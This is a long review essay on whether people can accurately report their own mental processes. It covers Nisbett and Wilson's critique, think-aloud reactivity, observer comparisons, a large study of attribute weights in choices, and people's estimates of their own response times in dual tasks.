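### What the model predicts for Nisbett and Wilson's cases

Ericsson and Simon would expect most of the false reports in the 1977 paper. The shopper who denied that position had influenced her choice of stockings could have learned of its effect only by comparing herself with shoppers who saw another arrangement. The students who read about the messy crib had to say how they would have felt without that passage, but they had never read the scene without it. In the dummy-pill experiment, the interviewer told people they had taken more shock than average and asked why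 they supposed they had. As Ericsson and Simon remark, it isn't clear that the interviewer was asking people to remember anything.

The word pairs are a harder case, because a link between "ocean-moon" and "Tide" could in principle have passed through a person's mind. Under the model, either the detergent's name came to mind directly, leaving nothing else to report, or the link was there briefly and people forgot it before anyone asked. Research on a related kind of learning suggests that the way people are questioned affects what they report. People learn to pair two words faster if they have already learned to link each of them to a third word. When experimenters questioned them informally at the end, they reported no such link. But when Dean and Martin showed people each word again and asked exactly what came to mind, a majority mentioned at least one linking word.

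Ericsson and Simon also point to an overlooked detail in Maier's study of the hanging cords. Everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who said the solution came all at once did not. They think the solution came so quickly that it pushed the hint out of memory. That is plausible, but people also credited the twirling weight, which was useless, so they can credit a hint without remembering its effect.

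The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know some mental contents and can often describe intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon point out that these are exactly what their own model places in short-term memory. The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "process", since intermediate results can show how someone multiplied two numbers but not why a shopper preferred the last pair of stockings.

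Ericsson and Simon admit that the studies in the 1977 paper contain little evidence of what people attended to, so their explanation of particular cases is partly speculation. This is a weakness in the model, because a defender could excuse any false report by saying that the person hadn't attended to the cause. To rule out that excuse, a researcher has to say in advance what a person must attend to to do the task, which is easy for multiplication but very hard for choosing stockings.

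### Whether speaking changes thinking

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 comparisons, covering nearly 3,500 participants, between people who spoke while working and people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down. The model predicts these results, though Ericsson, who helped develop it, also helped run the analysis.

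An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out, as reporter B's errors did in the invented timing example. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose the better of two gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21 on average) or a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32). It lowered accuracy by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and had no reliable effect on accuracy in anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. Averaged over all four tasks, it made no significant difference.

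The drop in addition fits the model, since Ericsson and Simon had warned in 1984 that speaking could disturb tasks that fill short-term memory. The model didn't predict the change in the gambles, and Russo and colleagues speculate that people multiplied more carefully when someone could hear them taking shortcuts. The pattern puzzles were the least affected, although they had seemed risky because people had to put shapes into words. Only six people did each task in each condition, so a few unusual individuals could have shifted the figures. Still, the study is a good reason to include a silent group instead of relying on theory to predict which tasks are safe.

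Wurgaft and colleagues ran a much larger study. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and 60 others to play without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the silent group 53%, a gap that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer per problem. But both groups tended to find the same problems hard. Problem difficulty correlated at 0.79 between the groups, nearly as high as the 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group, which suggests that thinking aloud did not change how people approached the task.

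Even so, a study can fail to find a difference that exists. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think‐Alouds and Eye Tracking*, recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide how large a difference they would ignore and then test whether the real one is smaller. In their study of advanced learners of English, thinking aloud did not affect comprehension but slightly improved recognition of invented words in the texts. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy* (2025) compared two separate studies, in which student teachers answered 54% and 58% of the shared questions correctly. It took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that thinking aloud had no effect, but an ordinary significance test can't support that conclusion.

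Thinking aloud can also change other reports. In a code-breaking experiment summarised in *Sample records for thinking aloud affect*, 16 silent participants overestimated how long they had taken by 94% on average, while 16 who thought aloud overestimated by 47%. A researcher who wants to study how people estimate their own timing should therefore not have them think aloud.

In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked 44 people whether thinking aloud had affected them, after they had spent half an hour learning about gut health online. The answers described 21 different effects, some contradictory. One person wrote that "My own voice interrupted my thought process", while another said that speaking helped them to concentrate. Both may be right about themselves, but they were reporting a cause after the event, without a silent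 group for comparison, so their answers have the same weaknesses as those Nisbett and Wilson collected.

A protocol may leave thinking undisturbed and still be of little use if it contains nothing that behaviour doesn't already show. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write formulas for how each of 72 people chose between gambles. When the model was given a person's spoken reasoning as well as their choices, its best formula fitted unseen choices better for 43 of the 72, and the average improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. For 69.4% of people, the type of formula also changed. The better fit suggests that the speech contained information about the choices. The change of type is harder to interpret, because Xie and colleagues do not report how often two searches using the choices alone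 would have produced different types.

### Describing faces and giving reasons

Asking people to report more than passing thoughts can impair what a researcher wants to measure. Mega and Volz (2014), in *Thinking about thinking*, recount an experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler in which people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a detailed description of the robber were markedly worse at picking him out of a set of photographs. Schooler calls this effect verbal overshadowing.

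In the original experiment, writing a description lowered identification by about 25 percentage points. Some thirty laboratories repeated the experiment for *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna and colleagues, 2014). Identification fell by only about 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the video, but by about 16 when they wrote it twenty minutes later, just before they saw the photographs. So the effect is real but depends heavily on timing, and it is probably smaller than the first study found.

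Schooler and his co-workers believe that simply thinking aloud can cause similar harm. Ericsson (2002) discusses overshadowing within the model he built with Simon. The procedures they recommend let people express their thoughts freely. The robbery experiment doesn't settle this dispute, because its witnesses had to describe a face in full, which is much more than saying what came to mind.

Giving reasons can affect preferences too. In a study by Schooler and Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author in 1977, students chose college courses. Mega and Volz report that students who first analysed why they preferred some courses made choices that agreed less with experts' opinions than other students' choices did. The experts' opinions are a debatable standard, since a student may have good personal reasons to want a course that experts dislike. But the study suggests a risk in asking for reasons before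 recording a preference, because people may come to favour the option that is easiest to justify and then report that new preference quite accurately.

### The researcher's choices

| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask during the task | The thought is still in short-term memory | Talkers score differently from a silent group, or go quiet at the hard parts |
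| Ask after the task | People can work without talking, which suits tasks that last only a few seconds | The account has more steps than people voice while working |
| Ask an open question | People use their own terms and don't learn what the researcher expects | Two coders can't agree on what the answers mean |
| Ask a closed question | The answers are easy to count and compare | People say yes to a step but can't describe it |
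| Ask what people thought | Memory may be enough to answer | The answers are full of "I usually" and "because" |
| Ask why they did it | The answers show what people believe about causes | People who never did the task give the same reasons |

Asking for a report afterwards can still disturb the task. Russo and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes changed even when people worked silently, apparently because they knew they would have to report later. What people can see while reporting also affects how much they say. After an addition problem, people who could see only their answer made 7.6 statements on average, while people who spoke as they added made 10.1. Those who could see the problem again made 13.3. Some of the extra statements probably came from redoing the sum, although the people who spoke while adding may also have left steps out. For longer activities, a researcher can use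 an elicitation interview, which guides people back to one moment, or sample their experience at random times, as Hurlburt does with his beeper.

Open questions favour people who talk easily. Van den Broek (2026), in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, warns that differences in verbal skill may affect how well people express their thoughts. He and his colleagues stop readers after every sentence and ask what they are thinking. Some struggling readers mostly repeat or paraphrase the text, perhaps because they make few inferences, or perhaps only because they don't voice the ones they make.

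Closed questions have the opposite problem, because people can easily answer them without remembering anything. A person who says, unprompted, "I was first trying to get X" gives better evidence of having pursued X than one who says yes when asked about it. Pressing for an answer is worse. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could tell from patterns on a screen whether he was about to win on a wheel of fortune. He said he didn't know how the winning and losing patterns differed, but when the experimenters insisted, he gave a description that contradicted the patterns he had seen. Researchers should make it easy to answer "I don't know."

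Any question should be about a particular occasion. People may answer "How do you do these problems?" with a theory, but they can at least try to answer "What went through your mind on that last one?" from memory. Ericsson and Simon praise the interviewers who asked pilots returning from combat to recall one occasion when they had felt badly disoriented, and then to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt that brought on the experience". But even this question ends by requiring the pilots to judge what caused the experience. A pilot could accurately remember flying into a cloud and still be wrong that it had made him dizzy.

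## Comparing reports with a model of the behaviour and with outside observers

A pilot who blames a cloud for his dizziness may be right, but a mechanic who has never flown might give the same answer. A researcher has to score both answers against the real cause to find out whether the pilot knows something the mechanic doesn't. If the mechanic does as well as the pilot, the pilot's accuracy is no evidence of introspection, since the mechanic did as well without it. If the mechanic does worse, the pilot probably had information that the mechanic lacked.

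Nisbett and Wilson proposed this comparison with observers because they thought a correct report wasn't enough to show that someone was aware of the cause. If people's reports are more accurate than the observers' guesses, they must have had some advantage, but equal accuracy doesn't show that they had none. For example, a woman who says she had toast for breakfast is remembering it, even if her neighbour could have guessed. And when observers are nearly always right, people's own reports can't be much more accurate.

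### Five facts about a job applicant

Nisbett and Bellows ran the comparison in 1977. They gave women a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, and they varied five facts: whether she was described as very attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant.

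The readers judged how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be towards clients, how intelligent she was and how flexible she would be. They then rated how far each fact had raised or lowered each judgement. The observers, who never saw a file, answered questions in the abstract, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect how much they liked her.

Nisbett and Wilson expected both groups to be right about intelligence, because people share clear ideas about what counts as evidence of it. They expected both groups to be wrong about the other judgements, and had chosen some of the facts to ensure this. For example, earlier research had shown that people give better ratings to someone they expect to meet, an effect few people would guess.

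| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence correlated at 0.98 with the real effects, slightly more than the readers' own reports did. For the other three judgements, the observers did about as badly as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the two groups' answers were too alike to have come from different sources.

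Each correlation compares group averages for only five facts, so the figures are less decisive than they look. If we treat the five as a sample of all the facts that might have gone into the file, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. Five points are therefore too few to support Nisbett and Wilson's description of the readers' accuracy on these judgements as "literally nil". The result for intelligence is firmer but less informative, because the observers' score of 0.98 left the readers almost no room to do better.

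### What an average can hide

The social psychologists Smith and Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that no accurate report could refute the theory. They also objected to the statistics. Nisbett and Bellows had compared the average of the readers' reports with the average of the real effects. This treats differences between readers as noise, although a reader with privileged access would know how she differed from the rest.

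An invented example shows how much this can hide. Four people choose between options with two attributes, A and B. They differ in their attribute weights, meaning how much each attribute counts in their choices.

| Person | True weights (A, B) | Own report | Observers' guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
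| Average | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the bottom row, the reports match the observers' guesses and both match the truth. By Nisbett and Bellows's method, these people would seem to know nothing about themselves that an outsider didn't. Yet every report is exactly right, and every guess is wrong by 1 on both attributes.

The same kind of average can also mislead researchers who don't study introspection. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, which covers experiments on how voters choose between candidates, shows that individual differences in strategy affect conclusions about how important an attribute is to the group. A moderate average weight for political experience could come from many voters who care about it a little or a few who care about it a lot.

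Averaging can explain why readers and observers matched, but not why the readers were wrong about liking. If every reader had reported her own weights correctly, the average report would have equalled the average effect. Some readers must therefore have erred in the same direction. They could still have known something about themselves. Suppose each reader knew roughly how much the coffee had put her off, but all of them overstated it by the same amount. The average report would then be wrong, but the differences between their reports would still reflect real differences between the readers. In the earlier error model, *a* would be far from 0 and *b* would be above 0.

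Smith and Miller reanalysed the original data person by person to look for such differences. MacCoun (1983) gives the details in *In Search of Introspection*, a master's thesis reviewing the early dispute. Readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average judgements when that fact was in the file. Smith and Miller called this clear evidence of access. MacCoun describes the correlations as small but significant.

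The readers' reports have another possible explanation. A reader who had just rated the applicant highly knew that she liked her, and may have attributed this to whatever pleasant facts she could remember. Outside observers could have made the same inference from the rating, but those in this study never saw one.

The design also made it impossible to score an individual properly. Each reader saw only one file, so nobody could know how that reader would have judged the same applicant without the coffee. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, made fun of such studies by saying that the ideal way to prove people lack self-insight is to show each person only one version, deceive them, and ask them to identify what the experimenter varied. Nisbett and Lee Ross had defended the design by arguing that "life itself has a between design". People don't meet the same lecturer in both a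 warm and a cold mood with everything else held constant. But someone who looks round a dozen flats in a month can compare them.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes (1981)* objects to treating the resemblance between participants' and observers' answers as evidence at all. Both groups may lack access, or both may be giving the answers the experiment seems to call for. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations unless researchers measure the pressure to answer in a particular way.

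### Scoring one person at a time

Several psychologists then changed the design so that each person judged many options. If someone rates 32 fictitious people who differ in looks, intelligence and politics, a researcher can calculate how strongly each trait affected the ratings and compare the result with the rater's own report. MacCoun recounts four such lines of research, which produced mixed results.

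Peter White's participants rated how much they would like 32 fictitious people. Some reported on each judgement immediately after making it. Others reported a week after finishing, when they had presumably forgotten how they judged and had only their general beliefs to go on. The immediate reports were more accurate for three of the five traits. The difference disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, which shows the averaging problem in real data.

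Peter Wright and Peter Rip used relatives as the outside observers. They asked 140 pupils and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges, then to rate the colleges' features for themselves and on behalf of the other two family members. People were more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them. In a second experiment, Wright and Rip led some people to rely on features they would normally have ignored, and these people gave less accurate reports. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this, since reports based on ordinary beliefs should fail when someone chooses in an unusual way.

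Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis warned their participants in advance that they would have to say what had influenced their judgements. The reports correlated at 0.42 with the real influences, but the correlation fell to 0.15 when Kraut and Lewis removed the part that uninformed observers' guesses could account for. Outside observers could therefore have matched most of the participants' accuracy. The participants did know something that the observers didn't, but it explained only about 2% of the remaining variation.

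Studies of mood found that people's own reports had no advantage over observers' judgments. Women in a study by Weiss and Brown recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end they said how much each influence had mattered. Their answers differed widely from the weights that Weiss and Brown calculated from the diaries, but were almost identical to the observers' answers. Timothy Wilson and two colleagues got the same result when they asked about predictors of mood instead of causes. Two months is a long time to remember such influences, and the women had probably never attended to the weather as a reason for their mood.

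MacCoun's own experiment included both a delay and better-informed outside observers. Students rated 32 fictitious people, and each observer then listened to a tape of one student reading out the descriptions and ratings. Accuracy averaged 0.35 across everyone in the study, including the observers, and no group was reliably more accurate than another. Reporting at once was no more accurate than reporting a week later, and telling students to attend to how they judged made no reliable difference.

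This failure is weaker evidence against privileged access than it seems. The study had only about fifty people in each role, and MacCoun calculated each person's accuracy from just five traits, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap. The traits' effects were also easy to predict from general beliefs, since students preferred attractive and outgoing people. MacCoun also suggests that the observers may have noticed their own reactions to the descriptions and reported those. In that case, the two groups would have tied because both used introspection.

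Each kind of outsider rules out something different.

| Outsider | What the outsider has to go on | Other explanations if the person still does better |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who reads a summary | Shared beliefs about causes | The person saw the materials and their own ratings |
| A relative | Shared beliefs and long acquaintance | The person remembers their own ratings |
| The same person a week later | Shared beliefs and beliefs about themselves | The person's memory of the ratings was fresher |
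| A stranger who sees every choice | Shared beliefs and the person's behaviour | The person has beliefs about themselves that the stranger doesn't share |

### A hundred choices and nine attributes

The largest test so far uses strangers who see every choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. People chose between homes to rent in two of the studies and between real films in the third. Each person made 100 choices between two options, shown side by side in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot, dialogue and cinematography for the films. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing, which discouraged them from clicking through without reading. The homes were hypothetical, but participants in the film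 study had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

The researchers needed an independent account of how each person chose, and they got it by fitting models to the choices. In the standard one, a person gives each option a value by multiplying each of its attributes by a weight and adding up the results:

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Here *x* is how the option scores on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight, from −1 to 1. A negative weight means the person wants less of something, such as traffic. People don't always choose the option with the higher value, so the model gives a probability:

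probability of choosing the first option = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*V*₁ − *V*₂)))

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two values, and *β* measures how consistently the person follows them. If someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and the rest 0, a large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 and 0.2) is worth 0.715 to her, and a small one with a fine kitchen (0.3 and 0.9) is worth 0.405. She should choose the large home 78% of the time if *β* is 4, and about 96% of the time if *β* is 10. A computer works backwards from her 100 choices to find the weights that best account for them.

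Many people don't choose like this, however, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models with three common shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the person does | How the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single attribute | Decides on one feature alone | One weight is 1 or −1 and the others are 0 |
| Equal weights | Counts every feature that matters equally | Each weight is 1, −1 or 0 |
| Better or worse | Notices only which option is better on each feature | The better option scores 1 on that feature and the other scores 0 |

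Someone can combine the third shortcut with either of the others, which gives six possible strategies, including the full calculation with no shortcuts. To check the method, the researchers simulated choosers with known strategies and ran the fitting procedure on their choices. The procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the simulated choosers and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

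Participants learned only after the last choice that they would have to report how they had chosen. For each shortcut, they read a description of someone who used it and someone who didn't, answered comprehension questions, and marked on a scale which person they resembled. They also reported their weights by rating how much they had cared about each attribute, ticking the ones they had cared about, and picking the one they had used most. Finally, they said which direction they preferred on each attribute.

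### How accurate the choosers were

For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. Each study had between 235 and 251 people after exclusions, which were mostly for inattention or confused answers.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
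| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row leaves out people who decided on one attribute throughout, who made up about half the people in the home studies and 15% in the film study. They could score a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, and most did, but leaving them out lowers the figures only a little. The third row addresses the possibility that people may know which attributes they ignored but not how they weighed the rest. Here accuracy falls more for films, to a moderate level.

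Morris and colleagues had also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the correlation for the home studies. Their average forecast was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty had the lowest average forecast, at 0.32.

The reports of strategy are much less impressive. Participants reported their own strategies correctly about 39% of the time overall. They did about twice as well as someone picking at random among the six strategies, or better, since a random pick would be right 17% of the time. But as the invented timing example showed, a constant guess can be hard to beat. The full calculation was the best description of 40% of participants across the studies, so a person who gave that answer for everyone would have been right about 40% of the time. The experts' average forecast here was 36%, almost exactly the accuracy in the home studies.

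The accuracy of individuals' reports ranged from perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured explained this variation, including reasoning ability, experience of renting homes and how much insight people believed they had. Some of the variation is probably noise, since nine attributes give only a rough score for one person. Still, a researcher can't identify who reports accurately by asking people how well they know themselves.

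### The paid observers

For the observer comparison, Morris and colleagues recruited 600 more people and paired each with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observers saw the same tables, waited the same seven seconds, learned which option the person had chosen, and pressed the same button. They then answered the same questions about that person. Unlike the original choosers, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, so if they did worse, lack of effort is unlikely to be the reason.

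The observers did worse. Their average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. The choosers were also between 24% and 35% more likely than the observers to report the whole strategy correctly. This is better evidence about strategies than the comparison with random guessing, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

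The result contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's explicit prediction that people's reports would in general be no more accurate than observers' predictions. But quoting the 0.80 alone would be misleading. Strangers with no inside information reached 0.63, so outsiders could infer much of what the choosers reported correctly about homes.

The nature of the choosers' advantage is less clear. The observers had enough evidence, since the computer worked out the weights from the same choices, but they couldn't work them out by watching. The choosers could in principle have studied their own choices and been better at it, but it is hard to see why, since the observers were watching for exactly this purpose and had money at stake.

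A more plausible advantage is that the choosers knew where they had looked. Someone who cares only about size can go straight to that row of the table, while an observer has to keep track of nine rows without knowing which ones matter. Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people know what they attend to. A recording of the chooser's eye movements, which is public evidence, might therefore help an observer close some of the gap.

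### Why earlier studies found less

Psychologists were comparing stated weights with calculated ones well before 1977. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971, most of it on clinical psychologists diagnosing patients and stockbrokers assessing shares, and concluded that people had poor insight into their own weights. But nearly all the studies had found at least some agreement between the two, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to professional training. Morris and colleagues' participants had no training in choosing rental homes from a table, so that explanation doesn't apply to them.

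Morris and colleagues think the earlier studies underrated the accuracy of people's reports because they assumed that everyone used the full calculation. If the model is wrong, an honest report can look false. Suppose a man counts size, quiet and kitchen equally but notices only which home is better on each. The first home is far larger (0.9 against 0.1), and the second is slightly quieter and has a slightly better kitchen (0.5 against 0.4 on both). He takes the second home because it is better on two of the three features.

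With equal weights, the full calculation gives the first home 1.7 and the second 1.1, but the man chose the second. The model predicts that choice only if size has less than a quarter of the weight of either of the other two factors. A researcher who relies on this model would therefore conclude that the man's report that all three mattered equally is false, even though it is true.

Many of the earlier studies also used small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences. But better methods haven't always produced high accuracy. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score, and then to state what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. In four studies, the average correlation between the stated weights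 and those calculated from their choices was only 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of teenagers were no more accurate than other people.

Cash and Oppenheimer also estimated how high the correlation could have been. They simulated people who chose exactly according to the weights that the real participants had stated, and analysed these choices in the same way. Even with perfect self-knowledge, the simulated people averaged only about 0.79, because 14 choices are too few to measure anyone's weights precisely. The real participants averaged well below that. But the simulated people always chose the school with the highest score. Real people are less consistent, which makes their weights harder to recover, so even with perfect self-knowledge they would probably average less than 0.79.

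The two teams also calculated different things. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who said they cared most about it really did. Morris and colleagues tested, for each person, whether the attributes that person rated highest really counted most. If nearly everyone cares about graduation rates and hardly anyone cares about another attribute, a person can score well on the second measure by reporting what most people care about, but if everyone gave that same answer, they would score nothing on the first.

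This makes Cash and Oppenheimer's lower figures less surprising, and in one respect their measure is the stricter test of self-knowledge, since shared beliefs alone can't produce a high score. However, they had no observers, so their results show how accurate people were but not whether outsiders could have done as well. The mistakes also didn't always affect the choice, since choosing by the stated weights would have led to a different school in only about one decision in five or six.

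The number of choices matters a great deal in a study of this kind. Morris and colleagues used 100 because simulations showed they needed that many to measure individual weights and strategies. A survey with a dozen choices may be enough to describe what a population wants but too short to judge whether one respondent describes her own preferences accurately.

### What the choosers may have known already

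Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Nisbett and Wilson had left this case open, since they tested only people who had no such warning. The instruction may have helped people notice what they were doing. It may also have changed what they did, by encouraging them to adopt a simple rule such as "take the bigger home", which is easy to follow for 100 rounds and remember afterwards. A survey that asks people without warning why they moved house may get less accurate answers.

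The task also left out the kind of cause that people were worst at reporting in 1977. The table listed every attribute, and participants reported only on those nine. Nobody asked them whether they tended to choose the option on the left, and the researchers excluded anyone who had chosen the same side more than 80% of the time. The two findings are therefore compatible, since someone could know precisely how much she cared about the kitchen and still, like the shoppers with the stockings, have no idea that position affected her. People choosing a real home aren't given a list of its relevant features, and Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has spelled out for them.

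The most serious doubt is whether the choosers learned their weights from the task. A man who has lived above a nightclub knows he will pay for quiet. He could have reported a high weight on traffic before making any choices, and his report would have been more accurate than the estimate of an observer who knew nothing of the nightclub. That would be real self-knowledge, but it would come from memory and beliefs about himself.

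Morris and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. First, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, though they should have had more memories to draw on. Second, observers who resembled the chooser demographically did no better than other observers, though they should have shared more of the chooser's beliefs. The second reason is rather weak, because the beliefs in question are personal, and two people of the same age, race and sex may feel quite differently about traffic.

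The researchers could improve the design by asking some people for their weights before they choose and others afterwards. If the earlier reports predicted the choices as well as the later ones, people would have learned nothing about their weights from making the choices. White's comparison of reports made immediately and a week later works on the same principle, because people's beliefs about themselves should change little in a week. His result suggests that people do learn something while judging, but MacCoun's larger delay study did not reliably reproduce it.

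A stronger test would change someone's weights in a way they couldn't predict. Researchers can't install new weights in a person, as they can in a language model, but Morris and colleagues point out that subtle visual cues can shift how people weigh attributes. Suppose a cue made people give the kitchen more weight than usual. People relying on what they already believed about themselves would wrongly report their usual weight, while those who had noticed how they were choosing would report the higher one.

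## Mapping a regular error in people's estimates of their own response times

Morris and colleagues had to fit a model to a hundred choices before they could judge whether someone's report was right. Response times are much easier to check because a computer can measure one on every trial. The person then estimates how long they took, and psychologists call this estimate an introspective response time. People make these estimates fairly well in many tasks. But when two quick tasks overlap, the second response slows by several hundred milliseconds, and people usually don't report the delay. This is probably the clearest case of reports that are wrong in one situation but informative in others.

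### One decision at a time

In the standard experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and presses a key with the left hand to say which it was. Soon after the tone starts, a plus or minus sign appears on a screen, and the person presses a key with the right hand to say which sign it is, giving both answers as fast as they can. The experimenter varies how soon the sign appears after the tone starts. As this gap shrinks, responses to the sign get much slower, while responses to the tone hardly change. Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period effect.

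The usual explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the stimulus, deciding on a response and moving the hand. A person can decide on only one response at a time, but perceiving or moving for one task can overlap with any stage of the other. Suppose in each task perceiving takes 100 ms, deciding 200 ms and moving 100 ms. The table shows two trials, with times in milliseconds from the start of the tone.

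| | 500 ms gap | 50 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision about the tone ends | 300 | 300 |
| Sign appears | 500 | 50 |
| Person has perceived the sign | 600 | 150 |
| Decision about the sign starts | 600 | 300 |
| Decision about the sign ends | 800 | 500 |
| Person presses the key for the sign | 900 | 600 |
| Response time for the sign | 400 | 550 |

With the long gap, the decision about the tone is over before the sign appears, so the second response takes 400 ms. With the short gap, the person has perceived the sign by 150 ms but can't start deciding about it until 300 ms. This 150 ms wait raises the response time to 550 ms. In this example, the wait is 200 ms minus the gap for any gap shorter than 200 ms.

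Someone who can't sense the wait will report 400 ms both times. This estimate is right after the long gap and 150 ms too low after the short one, so a researcher who knows the gap can predict the error. But someone with no sense of time, who said 400 ms after every task, would give the same two reports. The flat estimates are informative only if the same person's estimates change when something else slows their responses.

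### The missing wait

*Limits on introspection* (Corallo, Sackur and colleagues, 2008) was the first study to collect people's estimates of their own response times in a dual task. After every trial, participants marked a point on a line to show how long they had taken. The researchers then analysed the estimates with the usual methods for response times, including the additive-factors method. In this method, an experimenter makes a task harder in two ways, separately and together. If one change adds 40 ms on its own, the other adds 60 ms, and both together add 100 ms, they probably slow separate stages. If together they add much more or much less, they probably affect the same stage.

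When people did a single task, their estimates were "tightly correlated" with their real response times. When they did two tasks, the delay caused by the first was "totally absent" from their estimates. The second task was to compare numbers, and Bratzke and Janczyk (2020) point out in *Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance* that the estimates still reflected both how hard a number was to read and how hard the comparison was.

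Corallo and colleagues concluded that people's estimates match the time during which the central, decision-making stage is available to a task. In the invented example, that stage isn't available to the second task during the 150 ms wait, so the estimate doesn't include the wait.

The experiment had only 13 participants, and the follow-up by Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010), *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, had ten, but many later experiments have found the same thing. Marti and colleagues wanted to know which part of the trial people were leaving out of their estimates. After every trial, people gave four estimates: their response time for each task, the gap between the two stimuli, and the time between their decision on the first task and the appearance of the second stimulus. The researchers combined these to reconstruct an average trial as people had experienced it. Estimates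 of decision time correlated highly with the measured times, but people were largely unaware that the second stimulus had been waiting to be processed.

Two of the estimates suggested a reason. When both stimuli appeared together, people put them about 250 ms apart. When the second stimulus appeared well before the first decision was over, people failed to say so. In the invented trial with a 50 ms gap, the sign appears 250 ms before the decision about the tone ends, so the accurate answer is −250. But at the three shortest gaps, participants' average answers didn't differ from zero, as if the second stimulus had appeared just when they finished deciding about the first.

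Marti and colleagues think that people can't become conscious of a new stimulus while they are busy with another decision, so they start timing their response too late and leave the wait out of their estimates.

### What people do notice

Researchers have since tested which other delays people can report. *Introspection is not always blind to the costs of multitasking* (Bratzke and Bryce, 2019) describes a study in which 48 people judged two digits in succession, deciding for each whether it was odd or even, or whether it was above or below five. People are slower when they switch between the two kinds of judgement, even though the tasks never overlap. In *Timing of internal processes* (Bratzke and Bryce, 2022), 20 students switched between classifying digits and deciding whether a letter belonged to a set of two or six letters they had just memorised.

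Bratzke and Janczyk tested crosstalk, in which one task interferes with the other. They had 32 students identify a letter by pressing a key with one hand, and then its colour by pressing a switch with one foot. When the two responses were on opposite sides, even the hand response was slower, so the second task was already interfering with the first. In *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, Bryce and Bratzke (2014) gave 16 people a dual task in which visual noise obscured a plus or minus sign.

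| What slowed people down | Real delay (ms) | Delay in their estimates (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between judgements of digits | 226 | 116 |
| Switching between digits and letters | 76 | 45 |
| Remembering six letters instead of two | 81 | 40 |
| Hand and foot on opposite sides (hand response, short gap) | 57 | 34 |
| More visual noise on the sign | 49 | 66 |
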